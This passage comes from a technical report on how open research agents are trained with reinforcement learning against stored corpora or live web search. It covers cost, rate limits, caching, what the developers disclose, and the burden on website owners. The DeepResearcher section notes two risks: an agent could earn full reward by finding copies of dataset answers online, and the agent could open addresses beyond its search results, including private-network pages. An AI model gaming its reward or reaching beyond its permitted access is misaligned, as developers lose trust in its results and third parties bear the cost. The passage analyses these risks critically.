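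When the model closes a search tag, the software passes the query to E5, a model that converts text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software compares the query's vector with those of the Wikipedia passages and inserts the three closest passages into the rollout. Each search, answer or malformed attempt counts as one action, and the rollout ends after four actions.

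In one of the paper's examples, the question is where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. A model trained by RL without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume, read that it was by Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb, which left one action for the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as the model checking its conclusion.

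The reward was exact match alone, so grading needed no outside service. The training questions came from two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and tested them on seven question sets, again using the 2018 Wikipedia copy. The table gives average exact-match scores. For the two RL methods, it shows the better of the base and instruction-tuned variants. RAG here means retrieving passages once before answering.

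| Parameters | RAG | RL without search | Search-R1 (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.270 | 0.229 | 0.325 |
| 7 billion | 0.304 | 0.276 | 0.431 |
| 14 billion | 0.281 | 0.357 | 0.479 |

The paper's headline results are improvements over RAG of 41% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The 14-billion-parameter model scores 70% above RAG, but RL without search also beats RAG at that size, so part of the gain probably comes from RL itself rather than learning to search.

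The number of passages returned also affected the result. The 7-billion-parameter base model had an average score of 0.375 with one passage per search, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. Jin and colleagues suggest that one passage often misses the needed fact, while five include irrelevant text that may teach the model to ignore what it retrieves.

A PPO run lasted 500 updates with a batch size of 512. If that means 512 rollouts per update, the run produced 256,000 rollouts and at most about a million searches. The model searched more often as training went on, so extrapolating from an early count would underestimate the total. The developers could run all of these searches on their own machines.

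### Live search in Search-R1's code

The released code is consistent with the paper's description of what served the search queries in the experiments. In a March 2025 version of the README, Jin and colleagues give 127.0.0.1, the numerical form of `localhost`, as the example address for the search tool. They list support for Google, Bing and Brave under "To do", so the public code did not yet offer live search.

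Later users may have trained differently, because the code later supported Google and Bing. A later README by Jin and colleagues recommends running the search server, whether local or remote, separately from the training program, which needs only the server's address. According to the instructions in a modified copy of Jin and colleagues' repository, users set up live search by entering a SerpAPI key in `train_ppo.sh`. Because that file is a training script, it would send queries to a live search engine during RL, not just during evaluation.

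Knowing that a model was trained with Search-R1 therefore isn't enough to tell what its rollouts could access. Sun and colleagues' comparison run, for example, used Google. Other users probably kept the local default. The *search tool example*, a guide for verl, the RL framework on which Search-R1 is built, sets up Search-R1's local retriever, but users with their own retrieval service can skip that step.

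Researchers at the Chinese company Baichuan and several universities developed ReSearch at about the same time. It also uses RL to train Qwen2.5 models to search, without worked examples of reasoning. Sun and colleagues group it with Search-R1 and R1-Searcher among methods that usually search a fixed local collection such as Wikipedia, so ReSearch probably does too, though they do not say so specifically.

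### A language model as the search engine

ZeroSearch replaces the stored collection with a second language model that writes the search results. Sun and colleagues give two reasons: live searches are expensive in the numbers RL needs, and a developer can't control the quality of the results. They argue that poor results early in training can keep a model from learning what the task requires, and that results that are too good later on leave it with little to learn.

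Sun and colleagues took the simulator's training data from their earlier queries to a real search engine. A language model labelled each retrieved document useful if it contained enough information to answer its query, and noisy if it did not. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to write five documents of about 30 words each in response to a query, with the word "useful" or "noisy" in the prompt. During RL, the software can change the quality of the results by changing that word.

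The software makes noisy results more common as training proceeds. At update i of m, the probability of noisy results is

pᵢ = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

where b is 4 by default. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, p_start is 0 and p_end is 0.75. Halfway through training, 4^0.5 is 2, so the fraction is 1/3 and the probability is 25%. It reaches about 46% three-quarters of the way through and 75% at the end.

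Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a fixed noise probability of 50%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 34.5% exact match with the schedule and 32.6% with the fixed probability. The researchers attribute the difference to moving from easy to hard. However, the schedule for that model rises only from 0 to 25%, which works out to an average of about 10%, so the model also saw far fewer noisy results. The higher score could come from the order, the lower noise, or both.

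The simulator's prompt also includes the original training question and the correct answer, which Sun and colleagues added to extend what the simulator can write about. A vague query could therefore return the right answer even if a real search engine would have found nothing useful. They do not report a run without the answer in the prompt, so it is unclear how much the agent learned about writing good queries.

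The simulator can also invent the surrounding facts. One of the paper's examples of a useful result, about the 2018 Tour de France, correctly places Tom Dumoulin second but places Geraint Thomas, who won, third. The reward depends only on the final answer, so an error like this doesn't lower it unless the question depends on the incorrect fact.

Agents trained with simulated search engines could still use a real one. Sun and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with several simulators and with Google, then tested every version on live Google results. The average score was 30.5% after training with a 3-billion-parameter simulator, 33.5% with a 7-billion one, 34.5% with a 14-billion one and 32.8% with Google. These gaps are small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs. The results are therefore better evidence that simulators can roughly match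 live search on short factual questions than that they can outperform it. Later projects, including SearchGym, also provide evidence on transfer to live search.

During RL, the simulator ran on four GPUs and the agent trained on another four, with a reward based on word overlap. This setup doesn't need to send queries or answers to another company. If a user instead hosted the simulator with an outside provider, that provider would receive every query along with the training question and its answer. The Google run also shows that the team's training software could use live search, so a model trained with ZeroSearch's code needs the same settings check as one trained with Search-R1's.

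### Stored copies of the web

Wikipedia is much smaller than the web, and its pages are less likely to be incomplete or contradictory than those on ordinary sites. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a search service over two large stored web crawls. One is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, with about 87 million pages collected in 2022 from the most visited parts of the web. The other is a snapshot of FineWeb from the end of 2024, with more than 180 million documents. The FineWeb snapshot is more recent but noisier, so researchers can test how an agent copes with each.

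Ning and colleagues built the service for evaluation. They object that commercial search APIs cost money, reveal little about how they rank results, and change over time, so two teams that test the same agent months apart may be giving it different evidence. An agent could also use the service in RL rollouts. Coelho and Magalhães, who both worked on the service, later trained a search agent using a stored web crawl.

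The service has one function for searching and another for fetching a page by its address. The fetch function returns the text saved during the crawl, so the agent can read a news article without contacting the newspaper's site. This also lets a reader of the agent's report check a citation against the text the agent saw, even if the live page has since changed.

With the hosted version, every query and page request still travels over the internet to the service. Ning and colleagues say they don't log queries unless users opt in, but users can't verify this. They also release code for running the whole system locally, which avoids this traffic. Their evaluation uses a language model to grade reports, so the reports also go to another company if it hosts that model. The released search service covers only stored pages, but its interface resembles that of a commercial service, and Ning and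 colleagues tested existing research systems with both services. Switching an agent to live search would mean replacing its search tool.

BrowseComp-Plus applies similar reasoning to a test set. Agents usually answer the difficult questions in the BrowseComp benchmark by searching the live web. If an agent fails, it may have searched badly, or the search engine may not have returned the right page. BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 questions derived from BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, including some that people have verified as supporting the answers and others that look relevant but are misleading. Researchers can then see whether an agent found the evidence as well as whether it answered correctly.

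### OpenResearcher and its one use of the web

*OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stored collection to produce training examples for research agents. The final model is trained on these examples with supervised fine-tuning, not RL. The project still belongs among the offline substitutes because generating long research attempts involves about as many requests, of the same kinds, as RL rollouts do.

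They started with about 6,000 questions that require long searches. For each question, they sent Serper a query containing the question and its correct answer. They collected about 10,000 "gold" documents from the results, with the evidence needed to answer the questions. They mixed these with 15 million FineWeb documents, about 10 billion tokens, and indexed everything locally. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, then attempted each question 16 times without seeing the answer. It could search, open a document or find a phrase within one, for up to 150 turns.

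Li and colleagues kept more than 97,000 attempts after removing those that were malformed, too long or unfinished. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the roughly 55,000 that reached the correct answer. The model scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 20.8% without this training. With live search, it scored 26.3% on BrowseComp and 64.1% on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants.

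Li and colleagues also repeated the process without the gold documents. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 56.9% to 43.8%, but the accuracy of the model trained on its attempts fell much further, from 54.8% to 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus. The quality of the offline training therefore depended on a brief use of the live web beforehand. The trained model probably did so badly because attempts in a collection without the evidence show a model searching at length and then answering from memory or guessing. Wrong answers in the training data don't seem to explain the drop, since in a separate experiment a model trained only on incorrect attempts scored 55.1%, about the same as one trained only on correct attempts.

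Li and colleagues say they achieved their results "without any training on live web data". This is accurate for the searches in the training examples, which all used the local index, but the gold documents came from the live web. Collecting those documents also disclosed more than an ordinary search would, because Serper received each question together with its answer.

Some of the project's documentation could mislead readers about what the agent could reach. According to its description, the "open" tool accepts a full web address, and the prompt names the source as "web", but the tool read stored pages while the training examples were being generated. Li and colleagues also thank Serper for support, which fits their collection of gold documents and their live tests but is not evidence that the searches in the training examples were live.

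For live evaluation, they used Serper to answer the agent's searches, so the same approach can generate examples from the live web if a user connects the tools to it. They used GPT-4.1, a proprietary OpenAI model, to judge answers in their tests. If they called it through OpenAI's API, each judgment sent OpenAI the question, the agent's response and the correct answer. They don't say whether GPT-4.1 also selected the correct attempts for training.

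### Cost, repeatability and control

How much money offline training saves depends heavily on which search service a developer would otherwise use. Sun and colleagues compare their simulators with SerpAPI, at about $9.17 per thousand searches. A year later, Li and colleagues give $5 per thousand for SerpAPI and $1 for Serper. The table applies these prices to the 64,000 searches that Sun and colleagues estimate for one training run.

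| What answers 64,000 searches | Cost |
|---|---|
| SerpAPI, at the 2025 estimate | $586.70 |
| SerpAPI, at $5 per thousand | $320 |
| Serper, at $1 per thousand | $64 |
| 14-billion-parameter simulator | $70.80 |
| 7-billion-parameter simulator | $35.40 |
| 3-billion-parameter simulator | $17.70 |

At Serper's price, live search would cost slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter simulator that Sun and colleagues use by default. But they point out that the simulator's GPUs sit idle while the agent's weights update, so sharing one simulator between several training runs would lower its cost.

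At a larger scale, a stored collection is clearly cheaper. Li and colleagues estimate that their 5.76 million searches would have cost $5,760 from Serper or $28,800 from SerpAPI, compared with $0 for their own index, excluding hardware. Preparing the index took about eight hours on eight A100 GPUs, and serving it took four H100 GPUs during roughly two days of generation, or about 64 A100-hours and 190 H100-hours in total. Even at $4 per GPU-hour, that would be around $1,000.

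The search count is less certain. Li and colleagues report an average of 33.6 searches per attempt, which would make about 3.3 million searches for 97,000 attempts. The higher figure may include attempts they later discarded. With 3.3 million searches, the Serper bill would be closer to $3,300, still several times the hardware cost.

Failed attempts averaged 48.8 searches each, compared with 22.1 for successful ones, so the 43% of attempts that failed accounted for about 63% of the searches. A search company charges for every search, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A local index also has no rate limit, which matters when thousands of attempts run at once.

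A fixed collection also makes search results repeatable. Li and colleagues claim "perfect reproducibility across runs", which is reasonable for the search results but too strong for whole rollouts, because the model samples its words at random and may write different queries each time. Repeatable results are particularly useful in GRPO, which compares several rollouts on the same question. If a live page loads for one rollout and fails for another, GRPO may reward or penalise the model for something outside its control.

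Control over the collection also helps developers understand why an agent fails. With BrowseComp-Plus, Li and colleagues could check whether GPT-OSS-120B had seen the documents containing the evidence. The model answered correctly 62% of the time when one of these documents appeared in its search results and 87% of the time when it opened one. With live search, a developer would first have to work out which pages contained the evidence and whether they had changed.

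But a fixed corpus limits what the agent can encounter. An agent searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia can't find out what happened in 2025, and a stored crawl contains no pages published after it was made and no sites that respond differently to each visitor. Developers need the live web to update the collection.

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Li and colleagues give limiting the agent's access as a reason for training offline. Reduced network exposure is a side effect of decisions about cost and experimental control. A developer who chose a local index mainly to avoid search fees would have less reason to keep it if those fees fell, and switching software like Search-R1's to live search takes little more than a new address and an API key.

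## DeepResearcher and the work of training against live search

Once the search tool is live, a training run has to keep thousands of simultaneous rollouts supplied with results. DeepResearcher, which Zheng and colleagues released in April 2025, shows the work this involves. The team, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, calls it the first successful RL "at scale" on the real web. WebGPT, which the paper does not cite, had trained with live access more than three years earlier, so the claim depends on what counts as scale. DeepResearcher's RL training used about 139,000 rollouts, compared with an estimated 13,400 browsing sessions for the largest WebGPT model, which was 25 times the size.

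### From a question to a reward

Zheng and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained it with RL without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. They drew the training questions from four public datasets, and three-quarters of the questions require the model to combine several facts.

Two filters cut the questions down to 80,000. First, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, flagged any that were time-sensitive, subjective or potentially harmful. Then the team sampled ten answers to each remaining question from the starting model, without search, and dropped the question if any of the ten contained the correct answer. The first filter removes questions such as who currently runs Apple. This exclusion makes sense, since a fixed reference answer would go out of date. But live search has its clearest advantage over a stored copy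 on such questions, so without them the model had little need for fresh facts, and the live web mostly gave it practice with messier results.

The model has two tools. The search tool accepts a list of queries and returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. The browsing tool accepts a list of page addresses. In one of the team's printed examples, the model has to name the famous bridge in the birthplace of the composer of *Gloria in D Major*. It writes a plan, then sends two queries in one call, one for the composer and one for his birthplace. It concludes that the composer is Vivaldi, who was born in Venice, searches for a famous bridge there, and answers with the Rialto Bridge. It never opens a page, so it sends no requests to the websites in the results.

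In another example, the question is where the father of Djedefhor, an ancient Egyptian prince, was buried. The model notes that the first results are mostly about Denethor, Boromir's father in *The Lord of the Rings*. It rewords its queries, finds the name Khufu, and opens three pages in a single call to confirm it. Another search gives the burial place as the Great Pyramid of Giza.

When the main model requests a page, a separate browsing agent splits it into segments and reads the first. After each segment, the agent adds anything relevant to a short-term memory, then continues to the next segment, moves to another address or stops. If the opening segments are mostly irrelevant, it skips the rest of the page. If one call requests several pages, several reading agents work in parallel and another merges their findings. The main model receives only the collected information. GRPO trains only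 the main model, because the browsing agent's text counts as tool output and the software masks it.

In DeepResearcher, a rollout that breaks the required format gets a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward is the answer's F1 score, so a well-formed wrong answer usually gets 0. The reward does not depend on how many pages the agent requested or whose pages they were.

### Bursts, rate limits and blocked pages

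All 4,096 rollouts in an update start together, so their first searches come at almost the same time. Zheng and colleagues say that large bursts of simultaneous searches and page downloads, for example 4,096 at once, caused long delays. They spread the work over 50 CPU servers, so a burst of 4,096 would average about 82 operations per server. According to their README, each server runs a copy of the tool software, and a program on the training machine passes the model's calls to the servers on a list.

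The final version of the paper adds that the team used 50 servers because that was the hardware it had. A small number of more powerful machines with fast connections would also work, since the main requirement is to keep many requests open at once.

Extra servers do not help with a rate limit that an outside company sets. DeepResearcher gives 200 requests a second as an example but does not say whether a search provider or a language model host sets that limit. If it applies to search, sending a burst of 4,096 single-query searches takes about 20 seconds. Ten such rounds, the most a rollout allows, would take almost three and a half minutes per update, or just under two hours over 34 updates. The limit would therefore have slowed each burst without making the run impractical.

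Slow replies probably delayed training more than the limit did. Qu and colleagues measured about 0.15 seconds per search and 0.17 seconds per page on their stored copy of the web. They reported that this was roughly 10 times the speed of an online search engine and 46 times that of Jina's page reader, which implies about 1.5 seconds for a live search and 8 seconds for a live page. DeepResearcher downloaded its own pages and may have been faster or slower than Jina. Either way, all 4,096 rollouts contribute to a single update, so a few slow pages can delay it.

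Zheng and colleagues cached search results for seven days to reduce the number of calls and the cost. Week-old results do little harm because the team had removed time-sensitive questions.

The cache works only if the wording is identical. In the Djedefhor example, the model sends the query "who was Djedefhor's father and where was he buried" in two successive calls, and the cache could serve the second. The model later sends "place of burial of Khufu" and "Khufu burial site" together, which the cache could not match. Repeats across updates were probably uncommon, since 34 updates use at most 8,704 of the 80,000 questions. The 16 rollouts on one question are more likely to repeat each other's queries, but they also tend to search at the same time. Unless the software combines identical requests, several copies may go out before the first reply is cached.

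The team describes no similar cache for pages. If all 16 rollouts on a question chose the same Wikipedia article, Wikipedia might have received 16 requests for it within a minute or so.

Zheng and colleagues also report that websites' anti-crawling measures frequently led to irrelevant content or no response. They handle this by retrying, and use the same mechanism for errors from the search and language-model providers. They don't give the number of attempts, the delay between them or the success rate. A retry that starts only after an error would also miss some blocks, because a site may return a page that loads normally but contains only a CAPTCHA. The browsing agent would then presumably find the text irrelevant and move on.

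### How many requests the run could make

The batch settings put a firm limit on tool calls, though not on requests. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per update | 256 × 16 | 4,096 |
| Tool calls per update, at most | 4,096 × 10 | 40,960 |
| Rollouts in 34 updates | 4,096 × 34 | 139,264 |
| Tool calls in 34 updates, at most | 40,960 × 34 | 1,392,640 |
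| Tool calls, at 2.5 to 4.5 per rollout | 139,264 × 2.5 to 4.5 | About 350,000 to 630,000 |
| Searches and page visits, at 2.25 per tool call | The row above × 2.25 | About 780,000 to 1.4 million |

Zheng and colleagues don't give the total number of updates, so it is slightly uncertain. They report that the model was still increasing its tool calls on the hardest questions "even after 34 steps", and their training plots extend a little past 30.

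Most rollouts ended well before the tenth call. DeepResearcher plots the average number of tool calls by question difficulty, on an axis from about 2.5 to 4.5, and the averages rise during training. If the training rollouts behaved like the plotted questions, the run made between a quarter and a half of its possible calls.

However, a single call can cause several requests. The search tool requires at least one query, and neither the search tool nor the browsing tool sets a maximum number of queries or addresses per call. The four rollouts printed in the paper contain 12 tool calls with 22 queries and five page addresses, excluding two queries about filmmakers that appear in the Djedefhor example, probably by mistake. That is an average of 2.25 searches or page visits per call. The team chose these rollouts to illustrate particular behaviours, so the ratio may not be typical.

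Retries and redirects would add to the total, while cached searches would reduce it. The final row also leaves out the browsing agent's traffic. Reading a page in five segments takes one download but up to five requests to a language model, which leave the developers' machines if another company hosts that model. The team also tested the model throughout training on 125 questions from each of seven test sets, which added more searches.

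About four-fifths of the 27 operations in the printed rollouts are searches. If that share held for the whole run, it would have made about 640,000 to 1.15 million searches before caching. At the $1 per thousand that Li and colleagues later gave for Serper, those searches would cost roughly $640 to $1,150, plus language model fees. Qu and colleagues, who have a local alternative to promote, call live training prohibitively expensive, apparently citing DeepResearcher. Their own run made 73.2 million tool calls, which would take more than four days at 200 a second and, by their estimate, cost at least $59,000. Their objection is much stronger for a run of that size than for DeepResearcher's.

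### What the paper and repository disclose

The answers to the eight disclosure questions, given below, are mixed for the RL stage. They come from both versions of the paper and the repository's README.

| Question | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Live web during RL and evaluation | Stated |
| What answered queries | A live search engine, probably Google through Serper | Live search stated, provider inferable |
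| Page fetching | The team's 50 servers downloaded pages; a hosted model probably read them | Servers stated, hosted model inferable |
| Actions | Searching and opening pages, with no tool for forms or logins | Tools stated, read-only access inferable |
| Blocking and caching | Search results cached; no mention of blocked sites or robots.txt | Cache stated, blocking absent |
| Outside requests | Batch sizes and call limit given, but no count | Rough range inferable |
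| Code with a network connection | No code tool on the list | Inferable |
| Logs and review | Evaluation rollouts saved; no mention of training logs or a safety review | Evaluation logs stated, the rest absent |

It is unclear which company's search service was used. In the README, Zheng and colleagues tell users to enter a key for either Serper or Microsoft's Azure Bing and to set the search engine to match. The prompt in the paper describes the model's tool as performing a Google search. The preprint names Serper as an example of a live search service, but only when describing another system in the comparison. Google through Serper is therefore the best guess, and the configuration file from the actual run would settle the question.

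The README also reveals an outside company that the paper doesn't name. Users have to add a key for qwen-plus, a commercial Alibaba model, to the program that runs on the tool servers. The browsing agent needs a language model to read pages, so it very likely sends page text and the agent's query to whoever hosts qwen-plus. People who download only the trained model learn less still. The model card, GAIR's *DeepResearcher-7b* (2025), describes training with real web search but doesn't identify a search company or give any information about the requests. (GAIR is the Generative AI Research Lab, to which most of the team belongs.)

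The final paper adds a second DeepResearcher, trained the same way but against a local collection. Statements that DeepResearcher could reach the live web therefore apply only to the live version, which the paper's title refers to.

The tool descriptions suggest read-only access, but the restriction on which pages the model can open is weaker than WebGPT's numbered links. DeepResearcher writes each address itself and is instructed to use only addresses that appeared in the search results. Zheng and colleagues don't describe any check that enforces this. Without one, the model could contact a site that no search had returned, put text into an address, or request a page on the developers' private network. The software could prevent all of this by comparing each address with the earlier results before opening it.

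The DeepResearcher paper does not mention a filter like WebGPT's to stop the agent from finding ready-made answers. Its training questions come from well-known datasets, and copies of those datasets are on the web. An agent that found a copy could earn a full reward without doing the research, and GRPO would reinforce the search that led to it. The paper gives no sign that this happened, but it also reports no check for it.

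In their ethics statement, Zheng and colleagues discuss possible misuse of the finished agent, such as obtaining private information, and ask developers to follow privacy and legal standards. The statement doesn't cover how training affected the websites the agent visited. Zheng and colleagues also don't report which sites received the most requests, how many sites refused requests, or whether any site owners complained.

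### Retrying from the site owner's side

For the training team, a blocked page is a failed tool call that wastes part of a rollout and may lower the reward for reasons unrelated to the model's choices. The site's owner may have blocked it deliberately, since automated traffic costs money to serve and some owners object to AI developers using their pages at all.

Whether a retry is reasonable depends on why the first request failed. A timeout may only mean that the network was busy, and software routinely retries after one. If a website replies with status code 429, the visitor has sent too many requests, and the reply can include how long to wait. Code 403 means that the server refuses the request. A careful page fetcher would retry after a timeout, wait after a 429 and stop after a 403. Zheng and colleagues describe a single retry mechanism for both anti-crawling measures and rate limits.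 Their code may treat the cases differently, but neither the paper nor the README mentions a distinction.

A search company sells access, sets its own limit and can suspend a customer's key, whereas a website owner has no contract with the team and receives no payment. The team doesn't say whether its software identified itself to websites, so the owner may not know who is visiting.

The 50 servers could have made the traffic harder to recognise. Many sites limit visitors by counting requests from each internet address. Zheng and colleagues don't describe how the servers connected to the internet. If each had its own address, the traffic to a site might have looked like up to 50 light visitors instead of one heavy one, and a retry from a different server might have succeeded where the first request failed. They say they chose the number based on available hardware, and there is no sign that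 they meant to avoid detection.

DeepResearcher's training probably put a light load on most sites. The printed rollouts suggest around 150,000 to 260,000 page visits in total. Wikipedia, which can handle far more traffic than that, probably received a large share, because the team says the answers to the main test questions ultimately come from there. The only response to blocking that the team reports is retrying. It doesn't mention disguising the software as an ordinary browser or solving the puzzles that sites use to detect bots.

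Keeping the load light does not satisfy site owners who object to the use itself. Many owners express that objection in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site automated visitors should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and developers disagree about whether the file applies to an agent that opens a page because a user asked a question. During RL no user is waiting for the answer, so a user's request is a weaker reason to ignore the file in training than in a finished product. Masking doesn't fully resolve the objection either, because the page still affects training, which some owners don't want.

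A team could avoid much of this conflict with little effort. Caching pages as well as search results would prevent most of the repeated requests a site receives from 16 rollouts on the same question. The software could also limit its requests to each site and identify itself with a contact address. If the team published the number of visits and refusals for each site, outsiders could check how light the load was.

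## Other open research agents and the access each one documents

Open agents other than DeepResearcher have also been trained with live search. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) describes Fathom-Search-4B, a small search model from Fractal AI Research. *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) describes research agents that Salesforce trained from three existing reasoning models. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write long reports with citations. For Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba used an offline environment during development and live tools for the final training.

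The table covers only the RL stage. "No mention" means the paper's account of training doesn't cover the subject, not that the answer is no. The two maximums in the last row come from multiplying the published training settings.

| | Fathom-Search-4B | SFR-DeepResearch | Tongyi DeepResearch | DR Tulu-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What answered searches | Serper, live | A live search API "such as serper.dev" | A 2024 Wikipedia copy in development, then live Google results | Live Google results, probably through Serper, and Semantic Scholar |
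| Who fetched pages | Jina, and probably Fractal's own machines | Salesforce's own machines | Jina | Probably the developers' own machines, running Crawl4AI |
| Limit per rollout | 32 tool steps | No mention | None given for training; 128 calls in evaluation | 10 tool calls |
| Blocked sites | No mention | huggingface.co and others | No mention | No mention |
| Cache | No mention | Yes, for tool results | Yes, for tool results | Yes, for repeated queries |
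| Code execution | No code tool | Python, with network-related imports refused | Python in a sandbox, with no mention of its network connection | No code tool |
| Calls or cost | No count; at most 9.6 million tool steps | No count | No count | No count; at most 10.2 million tool calls, over 70 days |

### Agents whose access is unconfirmed

The table omits five other agents because their access during RL remains unconfirmed, though their developers may have disclosed it. *WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework "for real-world web-based environments", but that phrase doesn't identify what answered the queries. *WebExplorer* (2025) reports an average of more than 16 tool turns after RL, and *MiroThinker* (2025) reports that RL made the agent's tool use longer and deeper. These findings describe how much the agents searched but don't show where they searched.

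The other two agents are ASearcher and the one that Li, Zhang and Yin introduced in *WebSailor* (2025). Shao and colleagues list ASearcher among the agents with public training code, so its configuration files could probably show what web access it had during training. Shao and colleagues also say that ASearcher's developers trained separate models for different search backends. If so, the access has to be checked for each model.

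*WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of live access, describing RL rollouts that interact with "the real-world search environment". The agent can search, with an optional filter by year, or visit an address with a stated goal, and a second model then summarises the page. Live access is therefore likely, though the quoted phrase doesn't name a search provider. WebDancer's RL algorithm, DAPO, discards questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and samples others to replace them. The discarded attempts have already made their searches, so counting only the rollouts that contributed to an update would underestimate the traffic.

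*FALCA* (2026) puts a time limit on each rollout so that slow page visits don't hold up the rest of the batch. This suggests the agent visits live pages, since stored copies normally load in a fraction of a second. *LexiHorizon* (2026) states that training and evaluation used the same tools and search backend, so identifying the backend for one stage identifies it for both.

*REDSearcher* describes both the local document store and a dedicated server that handles "external environment calls during RL training", with fallbacks for when search or web crawling fails. A local store needs no web crawler, so this points to live access in at least some RL runs. But "external" could also mean external to the training software, and the two descriptions don't establish which runs used which source.

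### Fathom-Search: live access and a reward for browsing

Singh and colleagues trained Fathom-Search-4B from Qwen3-4B in two stages of RL, both with live search. They built their software on ReCall, for which they cite the ReSearch paper. ReSearch itself probably used a fixed local collection, so here too the name of the training framework would not reliably show whether a model had live web access.

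The first stage used 4,988 questions. Two OpenAI models with live search, o3 and o4-mini, wrote them from facts they found online. Each question had to draw on at least one fact from after the start of 2024. A question was kept only if both models could answer it and GPT-4o, without search, could not. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, removed time-sensitive questions for DeepResearcher.

Singh and colleagues describe the questions as impossible to answer without live web search, but the filters support only the weaker claim that the questions need information GPT-4o lacked. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia would be useless for many of them, though a recent and broad enough crawl might work.

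The agent has two tools. One sends a query to Serper and returns addresses, titles and extracts. The other takes an address and a goal, such as finding the year a company was founded, and returns only the relevant evidence. This second tool reads pages using Jina and two open-source programs: Crawl4AI, which downloads pages, and Trafilatura, which extracts their text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then answers from the page. The paper doesn't explain when the software used Jina and when it downloaded a page itself, so a site owner might have seen traffic from Jina or from the developers' own software.

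In the second stage, the reward itself depended on how the agent used the web. The problem was that an agent rewarded only for correct answers may start repeating identical tool calls. To discourage this, GPT-4.1 labels each call as new or redundant. A correct answer loses some of its reward if many of the calls were redundant. A wrong answer earns

r = 0.1 × F + 0.2 × min(1, S/8) + 0.2 × min(1, Q/16)

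where F is 1 if the rollout follows the required format, S is the number of new searches minus redundant ones, and Q is the same difference for page queries. Each page query counts as new if it opens an address for the first time to look for something new, or if it makes the one permitted cross-check of an earlier finding on another page.

Suppose two rollouts on the same question both give wrong answers in the right format. One has S = 4 and Q = 4, so it earns 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25. The other has S = 8 and Q = 16 and earns 0.5. If the other three rollouts also earn 0.25, the update makes the heavier browsing more likely, even though it didn't produce the correct answer. DeepResearcher's reward did not depend on how many pages the agent opened, whereas this one directly rewards the agent for opening more pages when its answer is wrong.

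This makes sense for training because a wrong answer after a thorough search may contain useful steps. The penalty for redundant calls should also prevent some pointless traffic. Attempts averaged 14,500 tokens with this reward, compared with 5,500 with the simpler one. Token counts don't show how many requests were made, but the developers said they aimed to extend tool use beyond 20 calls.

Each question had five rollouts per pass through the data, with up to 32 tool steps per rollout.

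| Stage | Calculation | Rollouts, at most | Tool steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,988 × 10 passes × 5 | 249,400 | 7,980,800 |
| Second | 5,077 × 2 passes × 5 | 50,770 | 1,624,640 |
| Total | | 300,170 | 9,605,440 |

The real figures were lower because, after each pass, the software removed questions that the model had solved in at least 90% of rollouts, meaning all five. The second stage also included mathematics questions, which may have needed little searching. Still, the maximum number of rollouts is more than twice DeepResearcher's estimated 139,000, and the whole project ran on one machine with eight GPUs, so a team can send a great deal of traffic to the web without a large cluster.

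### DR Tulu: seventy days of live calls

DR Tulu-8B also had live access throughout its final RL run, which Shao and colleagues say used "real tool calls". The model could search Google, open a web page or search the text of scientific papers through Semantic Scholar. The developers first fine-tuned it on about 16,000 worked examples, most of them from GPT-5, then ran RL for 4,000 updates.

The developers fetched live pages with Crawl4AI during RL, because it was free, and with Jina during evaluation. Crawl4AI runs on the developers' own machines, so websites probably received requests from those machines during training and from Jina's during evaluation. The paper names Serper as the search provider only for evaluation, but it mentions no change of provider, so RL probably used Serper too.

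Each update used 32 questions with eight rollouts each, so 4,000 updates produced 1,024,000 rollouts. With at most ten tool calls per rollout, the run made no more than 10.24 million calls. The worked examples for long-form questions averaged roughly three to five calls each. If the RL rollouts were similar, the total was closer to three to five million.

Even 10.24 million calls over 70 days average only about 1.7 a second. Yet Shao and colleagues say that adding computing power did not speed up training, because API rate limits held back the rollouts. Zheng and colleagues give 200 requests a second as an example of such a limit, so either DR Tulu had a much lower one or its calls came in bursts. Shao and colleagues don't say which service's limits held the rollouts back. The software cached repeated queries and limited simultaneous calls to each service, which would also have kept the load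 on those services steady.

Grading also required API calls. A long report has no single correct answer, so the reward comes mainly from a rubric, a list of question-specific criteria. GPT-4.1-mini scores the report on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average of these scores plus smaller rewards for format, searching and citations. The citation reward alone required so many API calls that the developers switched it off after 650 updates, then switched it back on for the last 650 when citation quality fell.

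The rubrics also drew on web content. For about 5,000 of the 9,000 training questions, a language model wrote the first criteria from the results of automated web searches run before RL began. During RL, GPT-4.1 read each group of rollouts, including what the agent had retrieved, and added criteria that distinguished better reports from worse ones.

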